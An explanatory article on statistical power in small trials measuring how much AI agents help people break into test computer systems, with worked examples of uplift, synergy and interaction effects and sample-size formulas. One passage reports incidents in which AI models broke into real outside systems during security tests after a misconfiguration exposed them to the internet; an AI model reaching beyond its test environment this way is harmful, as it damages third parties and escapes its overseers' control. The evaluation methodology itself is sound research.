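# Statistical power for detecting human-agent interaction effects in small hacking trials

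## What hacking trials compare and why their samples are small

In a hacking trial, people, AI systems or both try to break into computer systems that researchers have set aside for the purpose, all under the same time limit. Governments and AI developers run these trials to learn how much an AI model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Samples are often small because skilled participants are scarce and the networks they attack are expensive to prepare. As a result, the trials often have low statistical power, which is the probability of getting a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. The problem is worst when researchers want to know whether a person and an AI agent achieve more together than their separate results would suggest, because detecting such an interaction usually takes a much larger sample than a simple comparison does.

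### Operators, targets and conditions

Operators are the people who attempt the break-ins. Some trials recruit professional penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses. Others recruit students or beginners. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues tested 157 people at several skill levels in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026).

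A target is the system, network or challenge that an operator attacks. The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, a self-contained puzzle with a deliberate weakness. Whoever exploits the weakness reaches a secret string of text, the flag, and submits it as proof. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) held a 24-hour capture-the-flag competition at a university, with 17 challenges worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on difficulty. The organisers wrote all 17 for the event so that neither the contestants nor the AI models were likely to have seen the solutions.

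Longer trials take place on a range, an isolated network on which attacks can do no harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications (definition given in *ARCeR*, 2025). In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025), each operator worked for two eight-hour days on a range of about 40 virtual machines, while software imitated office workers browsing the web and exchanging email.

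Hacking trials usually measure whether the operator succeeds within the time limit. This outcome needs little human judgement, but it is coarse. Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, ran a series of studies with expert hackers, many of whom missed the final objective, so the team measured partial progress instead. More recently, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave an AI agent a set of challenges that people had been given eight hours to solve, and the agent solved each one in under an hour. When nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone succeeds, success rates cannot distinguish the conditions, however many operators take part.

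Three conditions matter here. In the human-alone condition, the operator works without the AI agent under study. The agent is an AI model that issues commands, reads the results and chooses its next step. In the agent-alone condition, it works until it succeeds or exhausts its budget. In the team condition, the operator and the agent work together. Uplift is the team's success rate minus the success rate of operators alone. To estimate it fairly, researchers randomly assign operators to the human-alone or the team condition, so that the groups differ only by chance, apart from the agent.

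Few studies test all three conditions: humans alone, agents alone and human-agent teams. Tang and colleagues followed 41 contestants who had an AI assistant and ran 12 agent set-ups on the same 17 challenges, but they had no randomised human-alone group because every contestant received the assistant. Lin and colleagues compared professional testers with agents but did not include a team condition.

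### Main effects, interactions and chance

Suppose half the operators in a trial are newcomers and half are experienced, and the true success rates are those in the table. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates in a real trial.

| Operators | Human-alone | Team | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Experienced | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Average of both | 35% | 55% | 20 points |

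The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factors. An interaction effect is a difference between differences, and measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the agent adds 30 percentage points for newcomers and 10 for experienced operators, so its main effect is 20 points (the average) and its interaction with experience is also 20 points (the difference). Whether the agent's contribution depends on who works with it, or on whether anyone does, is also a question about an interaction.

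A trial samples a limited number of operators, so its results differ from the true rates by chance. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. For a true success rate p and n operators who make one attempt each, it is √(p(1−p)/n). With 25 newcomers in the team condition and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is 10 percentage points, so an observed rate of 40% or 60% would not be surprising.

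With 25 operators in each of the four groups, 100 in all, the uplift has a standard error of about 13 points among newcomers and 14 among experienced operators. The interaction is the difference between the two uplifts, and the main effect is half their sum. Because the two estimates are independent, their difference and their sum have the same standard error, about 19 points. Halving the sum halves its error, so the main effect has a standard error of about 9.5 points, compared with 19 for the interaction.

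Researchers call an estimate statistically significant if, with no true effect, chance would produce one at least that far from zero in fewer than 5% of trials. The estimate must therefore be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which in this trial is 19 points for the main effect and 37 for the interaction. The true value of both is 20. By the usual normal approximation, the trial has 56% power for the main effect and 18% for the interaction, while planners conventionally aim for 80%. About 82 of every hundred such trials would end without a significant interaction, even though the agent helps newcomers three times as much as it helps experienced operators. Because the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, an interaction as a rule needs four times the sample of an equally large main effect, and sixteen times if it is half the size.

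One real trial with this structure is *The Tularosa Study* (2019), in which Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had 132 professional red teamers (people whose job is to play the attacker) try to break into a simulated company network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy machines and whether they told the red teamers that deception might be in use. At the end of the first day, the red teamers described how strongly they suspected deception, and raters scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without, a clear main effect. It was 3.21 with a warning and 2.58 without, a difference that was not significant. The published test implies that this analysis included about 65 of the red teamers, and the paper reports no test of the interaction, which is whether a warning matters more when decoys are present. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues believed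 this was the largest controlled experiment of its kind.

### What operators cost

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several AI agents test a live network of about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university. The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Each professional made between 3 and 13 valid findings, meaning weaknesses that were confirmed when checked.

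Based on the published results, the ten testers averaged 6.9 valid findings with a standard deviation of 3.6. The standard error of that average is about 1.1, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 to 9.5. Testing ten professionals cost $20,000 in fees, yet the average for professionals like them is still uncertain by a factor of two, even before any comparison. Lin and colleagues write that their samples were too small for hypothesis tests with sufficient power.

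The study's cost comparison needs some care. Lin and colleagues compare about $60 an hour for a professional tester with $18 an hour for one version of ARTEMIS, the agent system they built. The $60 corresponds to an average American salary, but the trial paid up to $200 an hour, because people who give up ten hours for an experiment don't charge a salaried rate. The $18 version came seventh in the overall ranking. A second configuration, at $59 an hour, came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Each configuration ran only once on the network, so the trial does not measure how much the agents' results vary from one attempt to the next.

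For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were running, human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Biology was the most common subject, and cybersecurity was one of several others. Trials with skilled hackers tend to fall well below that median. Beltz and colleagues had 19 operators in their first experiment and 20 in each of the next two, and Guarino and colleagues had 34 per study.

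The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave two reasons why recruitment is hard. Malicious attackers, whose behaviour matters most for security, will not sign up, so studies have to use students or professionals instead. Specialists are also expensive: one interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Guarino and colleagues likewise found expert hackers hard to find, expensive and short of time. They add a reason specific to this kind of experiment. An operator who fails on the first attempt cannot simply try again, because he or she now knows the network, so each lost session uses up a person from an already small pool.

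Recruiting for longer to get a larger sample also has a drawback, because the agent may change during the trial. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model began refusing more requests while the study was still being designed, after an update that removed access to the earlier version. An operator who joins in month three may be working with a different agent from the one who joined in month one, and the larger sample then gives a more precise estimate of a mixture of two treatments.

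Even well-funded organizations run short of people for long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares them with how long human experts take to do the same work. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, which take eight hours or more, and other experts might have been faster or slower. At the flat fee that Lin and colleagues paid, the 100-operator trial in the table would cost $200,000 in fees alone and have an 18% chance of detecting the interaction.

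### What agent runs and ranges cost

Agent runs are much cheaper. The $18-an-hour version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for 16 hours. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, the best agent set-up cost $96 in model fees and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Sperisen and colleagues spent less than $20 on their whole set of challenges.

Agent runs cost more on harder tasks. Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long, and AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens per attempt. Researchers who stop an agent early will underestimate it, but letting it run means paying for several long attempts, because a single run gives little information about a success rate. Still, researchers can buy more agent runs on any given day, which they can't do with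 experts' time.

The main cost of a cyber range is staff time. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), a scheme for rating ranges, counts licences, hardware or cloud fees, and staff effort as costs. Guarino and colleagues give one of the few published build times. Once they had designed a scenario, two developers did most of the construction in cycles of two to four weeks, or four to eight person-weeks per cycle, excluding design. Each operator attacked twice, once with the intervention under test and once without, and would have remembered the network if both sessions had used the same one. The team therefore made two variants of every scenario, each with a treatment and a control version, for four testbeds in all.

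Someone has to restore the range to its starting state between runs. Guarino and colleagues wrote tools that cleared the logs and deleted browser profiles and other traces, so that each machine would look new to the operator. Researchers can't reset a live network this way. The university in the study by Lin and colleagues repaired the weaknesses the testers found, so a second sample of operators could not face the same targets.

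Isolation keeps operators from disturbing one another's results and keeps the attacks from reaching outside systems. Beltz and colleagues gave every participant a separate copy of the network for the first reason. Anthropic's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* analyses four incidents, disclosed in 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. When the target is a live network, people have to contain the attacks. While the agents ran on the university's machines, one member of the research team watched every session and a member of the IT department watched the network.

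Recording the trials adds to their cost. Beltz and colleagues collected keystrokes, command histories and network traffic. The archive for their third experiment, which had 20 operators, came to 2.8 terabytes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues stored more than 1.5 terabytes of screen video. They also gave each operator only one day per network, although a normal engagement lasts a week or two, and called the limit "a monetary necessity".

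Ranges may be getting cheaper to build. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents assemble ranges from 239 ready-made vulnerable components. Setting up a candidate range and checking it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, and 1,148 of 1,840 candidates passed. These ranges were built to test agents, however, and a trial with people would still need the parallel variants and the recording. The demands on ranges are also rising. Sperisen and colleagues argue that passive targets are close to exhausted as a test of current models, and that future trials should include active defenders who notice and respond to attacks. Such trials cost considerably more to build, and their results depend on the skill of the defenders, who are specialists the researchers must also recruit.

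## Choosing which human-agent effect to estimate

Because operators and ranges are scarce, a small trial can usually estimate only one human-agent effect with any precision, and researchers have to choose that effect before recruiting. "Do people and agents work better together?" is too vague a question because at least five different quantities could measure this, and the same success rates can make one of them positive and another negative.

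The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI applies it to studies of how malicious people might use AI to do harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Here it means team minus human-alone, as defined earlier.

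### The 40-operator trial

The example from here on is an invented trial in which researchers build one target and recruit 40 operators. They randomly assign 20 to work alone and 20 to work with the agent, and they also run the agent by itself 20 times. Each operator makes one attempt, and every attempt uses a fresh copy of the target and the same time limit. Suppose the true success rates are 30% for operators alone (pH), 40% for the agent alone (pA) and 60% for teams (pT).

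| Contrast | Formula | Value in the trial | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | pT − pH | 60 − 30 = +30 points | Whether to give people the agent, or to restrict it |
| Synergy | pT − max(pH, pA) | 60 − 40 = +20 points | Whether to use a team or only the better partner |
| Additive interaction | pT − pH − pA | 60 − 30 − 40 = −10 points | Whether to put operator and agent on one target or on two |
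| Excess over independent attempts | pT − [1 − (1 − pH)(1 − pA)] | 60 − 58 = +2 points | Whether an operator and an agent on the same target should cooperate or work separately |
| Difference in uplift | (pT − pH) in one group minus (pT − pH) in another | Needs two groups of operators | Who gains most from access |

These values are calculated from the true rates, so sampling error does not explain why they differ. One researcher could truthfully report that the team outperformed each partner working alone by at least 20 points, and another that the interaction between operator and agent was negative.

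### What each contrast compares

Estimating uplift requires only two conditions. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least one group that had access to a language model and one that did not. That design measures the effect of access, but not how much of the effect depends on the operator. In the 40-operator trial, the agent would succeed 40% of the time if started and left to run unattended, so 10 of the 30 percentage points of uplift require no human skill.

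Synergy is a stricter standard than uplift. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines it by two conditions: the combination is more accurate than the human alone, and it is more accurate than the AI alone. Many researchers call the first condition human augmentation, which is the same as uplift. Synergy can therefore never exceed uplift, and the two are equal when the human is more accurate than the AI.

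In statistics textbooks, "interaction" usually means the additive interaction. Its full formula is pT − pH − pA + p0, where p0 is the success rate with neither partner present. In hacking, p0 is zero because nobody attacks the target, but it can be higher in other tasks, such as a true-or-false test, where guessing scores 50%. The formula also equals (pT − pH) − (pA − p0), the agent's contribution with an operator present minus its contribution without one. The agent adds 30 points with an operator and 40 points without one, so the interaction is −10 points.

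A negative additive interaction means that pairing people with agents produces fewer expected successes than having them work separately on different systems, not necessarily that they get in each other's way. A company might have 200 equally hard systems to test, 100 operators and enough agents for 100 runs. If it sends each operator and each agent to a different system, it can expect 30 break-ins by operators and 40 by agents, or 70 in total. If it pairs them up, it covers 100 systems and can expect 60. The additive interaction is the right contrast for that company, but it is a poor measure of teamwork because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If each partner succeeds 60% of the time alone, even a team that never fails has an additive interaction of −20 points.

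The excess over independent attempts avoids this problem. Suppose an operator and an agent attack separate copies of the same target without communicating, and the pair succeeds if either does. The pair fails only if both fail, which happens in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases, so it succeeds in 58%. The sum of the two rates, 70%, is too high because it counts twice the 12% of pairs in which both succeed. Those 12 percentage points are the difference between the additive interaction of −10 and the excess of +2. In general, the excess is larger than the additive interaction by pH × pA.

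Most of the synergy in the 40-operator trial therefore comes from having two attempts at the target. The gap between the agent alone (40%) and separate attempts by the agent and the operator (58%) accounts for 18 of the 20 points, and cooperation accounts for the other 2. At least one of two independent agent runs would succeed 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time, which is more often than the team does (60%) and avoids the operator's fee. This assumes that a failed run doesn't lower the next run's chance of success, which may be false where defenders notice the first attempt. Even so, a positive synergy alone is weak evidence that the operator is worth including.

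With several targets, researchers should calculate these benchmarks separately for each one. Suppose the rates of 30% and 40% are averages over two targets. Operators break the first 60% of the time and the agent breaks it 80% of the time, while neither ever breaks the second alone. At least one of them would succeed working separately 92% of the time on the first target and never on the second, for an average of 46%. If the team still averages 60%, its excess is 14 points. Putting the average rates into the formula would instead give 58% and an excess of 2 points. Synergy should also be calculated for each target, because the better partner on one may be the worse one on another.

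The difference in uplift between newcomers and experienced operators is the interaction discussed in the previous section, where it was 20 points. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, novices gained 18 points on the easiest series of challenges and technically trained participants gained 5, a difference of 13, although most of the uplift estimates were not significant. This difference matters to anyone who worries that AI will widen the pool of attackers, and estimating it doesn't require an agent-alone condition.

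### Human augmentation without synergy

Outside hacking, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, 2024) collected 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 results in total. They required every experiment to report all three success rates so they could calculate augmentation and synergy on the same data. To combine tasks with different scores, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

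Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone by g = 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better partner alone by g = 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Synergy, the gain over the better partner, was positive (g = 0.46) when the human was stronger alone and negative (g = −0.54) when the AI was.

Two experiments with the same design show the pattern. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%, so augmentation was +14 points and synergy was −4. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both +9. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but this is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not vary people's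 judgement separately from their skill.

Few of those experiments used generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis with studies of newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and select studies, extract their results, and update the analysis as new papers appear. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone, by g = 0.53, and worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by g = 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Dropping 8 outlying experiments reduced the second difference to 0.20, which was still significant.

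Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and nobody can calculate synergy for the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that experiments with an AI-alone condition may differ systematically from the others, and that smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone. In an exploratory comparison, they also found larger gains and better synergy when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

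Results vary widely around the average, and some experiments do find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model scored 0.534 on average over three stock-management problems, against 0.484 for the better of the two partners, a gain of about 10%. The significance test resampled the participants but not the problems, so it is better evidence that the gain would hold for other people on those three problems than that it would hold on other problems. The "human-only" participants had no language model, but they did work with the output of a conventional planning algorithm, as did the model in the AI-only condition.

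These results do not carry over directly to hacking, because most of the 2024 experiments were about decisions. When a person and an AI disagree about a hotel review, someone has to choose between two answers, usually without knowing which is right. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem that a fixed rule based only on the partners' overall accuracy cannot in general produce synergy; someone has to recognise which partner is wrong in each case. Their analysis of seven clinical case studies also describes a "dominance trap", in which an AI that is much more accurate than the clinicians discourages them from correcting its errors. In a hacking trial, a captured flag proves that the attempt succeeded, so two partners who work separately can submit whichever flag either of them finds. A hacking team should therefore achieve positive synergy more easily than a doctor with a diagnostic aid, provided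 that each partner sometimes succeeds where the other fails. This makes the excess over independent attempts a more demanding test of cooperation than positive synergy.

### What an agent-alone condition adds

A biology study shows how an AI-alone condition can change the conclusion of an uplift trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience difficult problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition participants could use several language models, and in the other they had only the internet, with AI-generated search summaries turned off. The 47 participants with a technical background did the long coding problems, each under a single condition. The other ten did the written and multiple-choice problems and alternated between conditions from task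 to task. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without the models and just over 17% with them. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted.

A report of only those results would correctly describe a large uplift, but Zhang and colleagues also tested the models without people. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Uplift over the internet-only condition was positive on seven of the eight sets, but synergy was strongly negative on these two, where novices would have scored higher by copying a model's answers.

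This matters for judging the risk of misuse because an attacker does not have to follow a trial's rules and can let the model work alone if it does better that way. The most an attacker can gain from access is the higher of pT and pA, minus pH. In the 40-operator trial, this equals the uplift of 30 points because the team does better than the agent. When the model alone does better than the team, as it did on these two biology tests, uplift understates the possible gain.

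Novices with models outscored models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The novices scored 0.278, the best model 0.211, and the average model 0.107. Synergy is about 7 points against the best model and 17 against the average one, and a researcher who had not chosen the baseline in advance could report either. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 0.413, almost the same as the average model's 0.411.

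However, the conditions were not equal. On the multiple-choice and short-answer sets, each model received a single prompt per question, while participants had 1.5 to 6 hours and could consult several models. The model-alone scores are therefore probably too low, which makes the two negative results more convincing and the positive one less so. On the longest task, the participants' instructions left out a section that accounted for 3 of the 10 grading criteria for one of the six parts. Two of the four models also refused most or all of the prompts on that task, and the researchers lowered the models' average by scoring each refusal as zero. To measure synergy fairly, researchers have to give the model the same instructions, tools and time when it works alone as when it works with a person.

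They also have to test the same model. The challenges that the agent solved for Sperisen and colleagues came from the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, in which almost nobody had finished the harder ones, with or without AI. The large gap between the agent and the participants who had AI doesn't measure negative synergy alone, because those participants used chatbots from 2025 and the agent ran on models from 2026. The gap combines the effect of a newer model with the effect of removing the human from most of the work.

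How operators use the agent also affects what the team condition measures. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, many contestants began by treating the assistant as a partner and ended by handing it whole tasks. Poor prompts and missing context then held them back, which the agents avoided by writing their own prompts. If the operators in a trial delegate everything, the difference between the team and agent-alone conditions is the effect of having an amateur manage the agent.

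### Fixing the contrast before the data arrive

Researchers who choose a contrast after seeing the results can almost always find an effect. Suppose operators and agents each succeed some of the time when alone. Uplift is zero only if pT = pH, and the additive interaction is zero only if pT = pH + pA. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one effect exists, and a large enough trial will detect it. Readers can therefore learn little from a significant result unless the researchers named the contrast beforehand.

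The usual safeguard is pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan before they collect data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers pre-register, name in advance any subgroups they intend to compare, plan the sample for interactions, and label everything else exploratory. For new claims about AI, it proposes a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Small trials will seldom meet this stricter threshold.

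To estimate synergy, the plan should name the partner that serves as the baseline, or state that the team must beat both. In the 40-operator trial, the agent is truly better than the operators, but with 20 attempts each, the operators would score higher by chance in about one trial in five. Choosing whichever partner happened to do better therefore introduces a bias (see the section on exaggerated effects). The plan should also specify the agent's version and token budget, and the tools available to operators working alone.

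For a difference in uplift, the plan also has to state the scale. If novices rise from 5% to 20% and experts from 50% to 70%, experts gain more in percentage points (20 against 15), while novices gain more in relative terms (four times the rate against 1.4 times). Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The ratio of the two accuracy rates, 17% to 5%, is about 3.4, and the gain is about 12 points. Ratios will support the expectation that AI helps novices most more often than points will, because novices start from a lower rate.

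The choice also determines how many operators the trial needs, since some of these contrasts need far more than others. Researchers can test whether their plan is specific enough by writing the sentence they hope to publish, with blanks for the numbers: "Among professional testers given four hours on this target, access to this version of the agent changed the success rate by __ points (interval __ to __), compared with testers who had their usual tools and no agent." If two colleagues could fill in the blanks from different columns of the same results, the plan does not yet specify which contrast to estimate.

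## Calculating the sample an interaction needs

In the 100-operator trial of the first section, the interaction had twice the standard error of the main effect. The same ratio holds in every balanced trial, meaning one with equal numbers of operators in each group. The number of extra operators needed to detect the interaction depends on its size relative to the main effect, which researchers have to guess before they recruit.

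### Why the standard error doubles

Suppose N operators take part, half newcomers and half experienced, and researchers randomly give the agent to half of each kind. This makes four groups of N/4. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual results. For an attempt that succeeds with probability p, σ is √(p(1−p)). It is at most 0.5 and stays above 0.45 for success rates between 30% and 70%, so treating it as equal in every group introduces little error.

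The average of m independent results has a variance of σ²/m, which is the square of its standard error. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, because an error in either average shifts the difference.

The main effect is the average result of the N/2 operators with the agent minus the average of the N/2 without it. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = √(4σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

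The interaction is the uplift among newcomers minus the uplift among experienced operators. It involves four averages, each over N/4 operators, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = √(16σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

Each uplift is estimated from only half of the operators, so its standard error is √2 times the main effect's. Subtracting one uplift from the other multiplies the standard error by √2 again. With N = 100 and σ about 0.47, the formulas give the standard errors found earlier, 9.5 points for the main effect and 19 for the interaction.

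### Factors of 16, 4 and 1

Power depends on how many standard errors separate the true effect from zero. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) works through an exam question that asks for a study's power to detect an interaction when the study has 80% power to detect a main effect twice as large.

A study has 80% power when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the other 0.84 puts 80% of estimates beyond that threshold. Suppose the main effect is 2.8 with a standard error of 1, and the interaction is half as large, 1.4, with a standard error of 2. The interaction is then only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so about 10% of such studies would find it significant. Their estimates would be more than three times too large on average (the section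 on exaggerated effects explains why). Because 0.7 is a quarter of 2.8 and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the interaction needs 4² = 16 times as many people as the main effect for the same power.

That argument combines algebra with an assumption about the size of the interaction. Gelman (2023), a follow-up with the same title, keeps the main effect at 20 and varies how much the effect differs between two groups.

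| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |

A few sentences of the 2023 post swap the main effect and the interaction, but the arithmetic is right. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a guide for medical researchers, shows the same ratios in numbers of patients. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs 664 patients to detect an interaction of 0.6, 2,656 to detect one of 0.3, and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

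The invented trial in the first section, in which newcomers gained 30 points and experienced operators 10, has the pattern in the middle row. Gelman takes the top row as his default because a treatment that works tends to work for most people, though he told a sceptical reader that the right ratio depends on the application. There is reason to expect larger interactions with AI agents, because an agent that can do most of the job unaided might bring newcomers up to the level of experts, who would themselves gain little from it. But planning for a large interaction is the riskier choice. If researchers recruit only enough operators for the bottom row and the agent turns out to help everyone by similar amounts, their trial will have about 10% power to detect the interaction.

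### When the agent helps only one group

Researchers often test for an interaction in a second study. Suppose a first trial shows that the agent helps newcomers, and a follow-up adds experienced operators to show that the benefit disappears. On the research-methods blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn explains that the follow-up needs at least twice as many people per group to match the first trial's power. Because it has four groups instead of two, it needs at least four times as many people in total. This rule holds whatever power the first trial had, because the follow-up tests whether the same effect disappears. If the first trial had 80% power, a follow-up with the same group size has only 51%.

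His example is a 1988 psychology paper in which people rated cartoons while holding a pen in their teeth or their lips. The first study had 31 people per group. The second, which tested whether a change in timing removed the effect, needed at least 62 per group but had 21. If the effect shrinks by 70% rather than disappearing, the follow-up needs four times as many people per group as the first study, and eight times as many in total.

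If an agent raises newcomers' success rate in a hacking trial from 30% to 60%, detecting that effect with 80% power takes 40 newcomers in each condition, or 80 in all. If experienced operators succeed 60% of the time with or without the agent, detecting the interaction with the same power takes 82 people in each of the four groups, or 328 in all.

Simonsohn's factor of four differs from the bottom row of the table, where an effect that vanishes in one group needs no extra sample, because the two calculations compare the interaction with different effects. Gelman compares it with the average effect over everyone, which is 20 rather than 40 because it includes the people who gain nothing. Simonsohn compares it with the full effect of 40 in the group that responds. An uplift trial with only newcomers measures that full effect, so his factor is the one to use when planning a follow-up to it.

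### Whether coding changes the power

Some researchers deny that interactions are harder to detect. CADIO, a centre that promotes factorial experiments (which vary several factors at once) for improving health programmes, lists the claim that they are among its "misconceptions". Its argument is based on a regression that codes both factors as −1 and +1, for agent absent and present and for newcomer and experienced. Every coefficient then has the same standard error, σ/√N, so coefficients of equal size have equal power, whether they describe main effects or interactions.

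The statement is true, but equal coefficients do not mean equal effects. Moving from −1 to +1 is a change of two units, so a main effect's coefficient is half the main effect. The interaction's coefficient is a quarter of the difference between the two uplifts. In the 100-operator trial, the agent's coefficient is 10 points and the interaction's is 5, with the same standard error, so the power is still 56% for the agent's main effect and 18% for the interaction. The coefficients match only when the interaction is twice the main effect, which is the case in the bottom row of Gelman's table.

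Jones (2025), in *Do factorial designs really provide equal power for interactions as main effects?*, simulated a case where the interaction has about the same power as the main effects. The simulation had two treatments and nine people in each of four groups. The average outcome was 0.5 with no treatment, 0.5 with either treatment alone and 2.5 with both. Power was 82% or 83% for both main effects and the interaction. In a hacking trial, this pattern would mean that neither the operator nor the agent achieves anything without the other. Jones calls the pattern contrived. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a demonstration from the MRC CBU, a neuroscience unit in Cambridge, also finds equal power, about 35% for each effect with 40 subjects, and it too starts by setting the coefficients equal. It acknowledges that interactions may be smaller in practice but does not examine that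 question.

*Analysis and sample-size determination for 2ᴷ audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) reanalyses an experiment that sent 96 Californian lawyers emails from invented clients whose names and details signalled race, gender and income. Men got replies about 21 percentage points more often than women among apparently high-income clients, but there was no difference among low-income clients. Gender and its interaction with income therefore had the same coefficient and the same p-value, 0.26. With only 12 lawyers per version of the email, chance could easily have produced this pattern.

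Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, trace the dispute to 1935. The agricultural statistician Frank Yates had defined an interaction as half the difference between two effects, partly so that its estimate would be as precise as that of a main effect. Jerzy Neyman objected that interactions of plausible size were "practically undetectable" in factorial experiments. Yates replied that no other kind of experiment could assess interactions at all, and that evidence for them builds up over a series of trials. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that only trials that aim to estimate each treatment's separate effect need a much larger sample. That is correct on Yates's scale, but his definition halves both the effect and its standard error, so for a given set of success rates, the test and the number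 of operators it needs stay the same. Researchers can avoid the confusion by stating the interaction they expect in percentage points and the success rates that would produce it.

The interaction test also has to use the same scale as the sample size calculation. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* notes that epidemiologists often use logistic regression. Its interaction term measures a ratio of odds ratios instead of a difference in percentage points. If the agent raises newcomers from 10% to 30% and experts from 40% to 60%, both gain 20 points, so the additive interaction is zero. The odds ratios are 3.9 and 2.3, so there is still an interaction on the logistic scale. A sample size calculated for one test is therefore a poor guide to the power of the other.

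Sorting operators into the wrong skill groups reduces power, and no choice of coding recovers it. In the MRC CBU simulations, noise in measuring two factors weakens their interaction more than either main effect. If there are two equal skill groups and a questionnaire misclassifies 20% of the operators in each, the observed difference in uplift shrinks to 60% of its true size. The trial then needs about 2.8 times as many operators to keep the same power.

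### Power in the 40-operator trial

In the 40-operator trial, operators alone succeed 30% of the time, the agent alone 40% and teams 60%, with 20 attempts each. Every result is a success or a failure, so the variances follow from the rates. Let Δ be the true value of the contrast and V the sum of p(1−p) over the conditions that it compares. With n attempts per condition,

standard error = √(V/n)

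power = Φ(|Δ|/SE − 1.96) + Φ(−|Δ|/SE − 1.96)

n for 80% power = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ² ≈ 7.85 × V/Δ²

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The second term of the power formula covers significant estimates in the wrong direction and is usually tiny.

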